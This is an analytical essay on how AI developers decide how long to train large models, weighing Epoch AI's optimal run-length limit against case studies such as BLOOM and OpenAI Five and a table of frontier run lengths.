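The student also emailed AI researchers to ask how they decided how long to train. The post reports only that many did not respond, and that many of those who did said they could not reveal the information. It doesn't give the number of people contacted, replies or refusals, so readers can't calculate a response rate. They also can't tell whether the refusals came from leading companies.

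The evidence the student used came from the chat server of EleutherAI, an open research group that trains and publishes language models. People there said that they and other researchers don't generally try to maximise compute per dollar and rarely think about delaying a run to get better hardware. They thought progress in hardware and software was too hard to predict, especially because hardware improves in large jumps.

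The EleutherAI developers are credible about their own work, and they had experience with long runs. Epoch AI lists a training time of 90 days for EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B. Their testimony shows that at least one serious group of developers doesn't plan as the theory assumes. We can't tell from it how common this is, because people who chat in an open research community have the least to hide and are the least likely to be spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run.

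Their claims about other developers are hearsay. For example, they claimed that OpenAI lengthened GPT-4's training by switching to different chips partway through. Even if that is true, it isn't evidence against every version of the theory, because Sevilla and colleagues had already considered developers who upgrade their chips during a run.

Published accounts of individual decisions are more useful than general remarks. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) describes how BigScience planned BLOOM. BigScience had 18 weeks on 416 A100s in a French public supercomputer. It set aside 32 chips as spares, which left 384 chips and 1,161,216 chip-hours. It converted this into a number of operations, subtracted a safety margin for downtime, and chose a model size and amount of text to fit. It rejected the fastest of its three final designs because one component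 was much larger than in comparable models. It picked the faster of the other two, partly because that allowed more training in the same 18 weeks.

BigScience therefore took BLOOM's run length as given when it planned the model. It couldn't exchange its supercomputer time for newer chips, so it had nothing to gain by waiting. *BLOOM* reports that the run used 1,082,990 chip-hours, or 93% of the allocation. Dividing by 384 chips gives the 117 days in Epoch AI's list. Dividing by all 416 gives 108 days, which is closer to the "about 3.5 months" that BigScience reported, so Epoch AI's figure may be more than a week too long.

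OpenAI Five's run lasted so long because starting again after every change would have cost too much. Berner and colleagues moved to a new version of the game eight days before playing the world champions, too late to train a new model from scratch. OpenAI had a deadline, as in the theory, but it was trying to preserve the training it had already done.

These two cases show that a fixed allocation of machine time and the value of past training can each determine how long a run lasts. Two projects, both unusually open, are not enough to estimate how often either happens.

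### Epoch AI's reply and its new limit

An Epoch AI staff member later commented on the student's post. Recent large runs often took up to 90 days, and at the 30% yearly growth the commenter cited, runs would reach nine months by the end of the decade. The commenter still found the original argument convincing and expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold, at least while hardware and algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

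The reply nearly agreed with the student about how developers decide how long to train. As the commenter understood it, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. The commenter didn't mention compute per dollar. They still disagree about whether the limit matters if nobody is aiming for it.

Epoch AI made a similar argument in Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which explains that runs rarely exceed six months because no lab wants to release a model that is already outdated. That is a plausible reason, but the article offers no evidence that labs actually stop for it. It also notes that developers have scaled up mainly by adding chips. The original transformer trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours in 2017, and Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 for around two months. The number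 of chips grew 2,000-fold and the time about 120-fold. (Epoch AI's own list gives 89 days for the same Llama model.)

In 2025 Epoch AI recalculated the limit for the case in which chips and algorithms improve, using new growth rates of 1.35-fold a year for chips and threefold for algorithms:

12 months ÷ (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 8.6 months

The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI estimates at twofold to sixfold a year. At sixfold, the formula gives 5.7 months, so a six-month run would be too long.

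Epoch AI left growing budgets out of the new calculation because developers can add chips during a run. But its May 2026 addition suggests that growing budgets still shorten the best run if developers must keep the training recipe they started with, because money that arrives later buys chips that run an outdated recipe. At the 2022 growth rates, this lowered the limit from 14.6 months to 10.2. The 8.6-month figure would probably fall as well.

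Epoch AI projects that training runs for frontier language models will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029, if run lengths keep growing 1.4-fold a year. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so if run lengths stopped growing, training compute would grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster.

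The largest models in its list don't show this growth. Six of them used more than 10^25 FLOP, and their run lengths are all between 89 and 104 days.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Run length (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 |
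| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |

If run lengths had grown 1.4-fold a year, a 95-day run in March 2023 would have become about 180 days by February 2025. Growing at that rate from Grok 3's 90 days instead, run lengths would reach 8.6 months in spring 2028, about a year later than Epoch AI's central date. The sample is only six models, and some of the lengths are outsiders' guesses. The people guessing may have copied from one another the assumption that a big run takes about three months.

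If the figures are right, they are evidence against the idea that competition pushes the largest models towards the best run length. Sevilla and colleagues would expect the leading developers to train for close to 8.6 months, but all six train for about a third of that time. A three-month run gets 67% of the best possible compute per dollar at the new growth rates, and a company might be willing to give up the other third to release its model five months earlier, which is the trade-off the Epoch AI commenter described. The limit could still be correct, but it would do little to explain how developers choose among shorter runs.

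### Records that could settle the question

The most useful facts missing from the public records are the dates when developers bought their chips and started training, because the theory is about those dates. Epoch AI's *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* assumes both dates. Moving them by weeks or months changed the estimated costs by between −4% and +10% on average and did not change their growth rate, so the assumption did no harm there. But an error of 60 days would matter in a test of when developers choose to start, because it is two-thirds the length of a typical frontier run.

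With real dates, researchers could check whether runs are common just after a new generation of chips goes on sale and rare just before. That would be strong evidence that developers wait for hardware. An even spread would suggest that they start when the chips, data and staff they already have are ready. The records would also need to show whether the developer owned or rented the chips, and what the chips were used for after the run, since the full purchase price is the right cost only if the chips were used for nothing else.

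Researchers also need to know what developers planned. A survey could ask what determined the length of a team's last large run and offer answers such as a release date, an allocation of machine time, the number of chips on hand, the amount of training data, or the point at which the model stopped improving. People who aren't allowed to reveal how long a run took might still be able to choose one of these, because the answers contain no figures a competitor could use. The survey team should publish how many people it asked, how many refused, and what kind of organisation they worked for. The 2023 enquiry did not publish this information.

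The next few years of frontier runs will test the limit itself. A competitive model from a run that clearly lasted longer than 14 months, on purchased chips and with a fixed recipe, would refute it. Runs that stop lengthening at eight or nine months would be harder to interpret, because companies could also stop there for fear of losing customers. The two explanations could lead to different run lengths if chips and algorithms started improving more slowly. The best length in Epoch AI's theory would increase, whereas companies that fear being late would lengthen their runs only if their rivals also released models less often. Telling the explanations apart would take dated records from several companies over several years.
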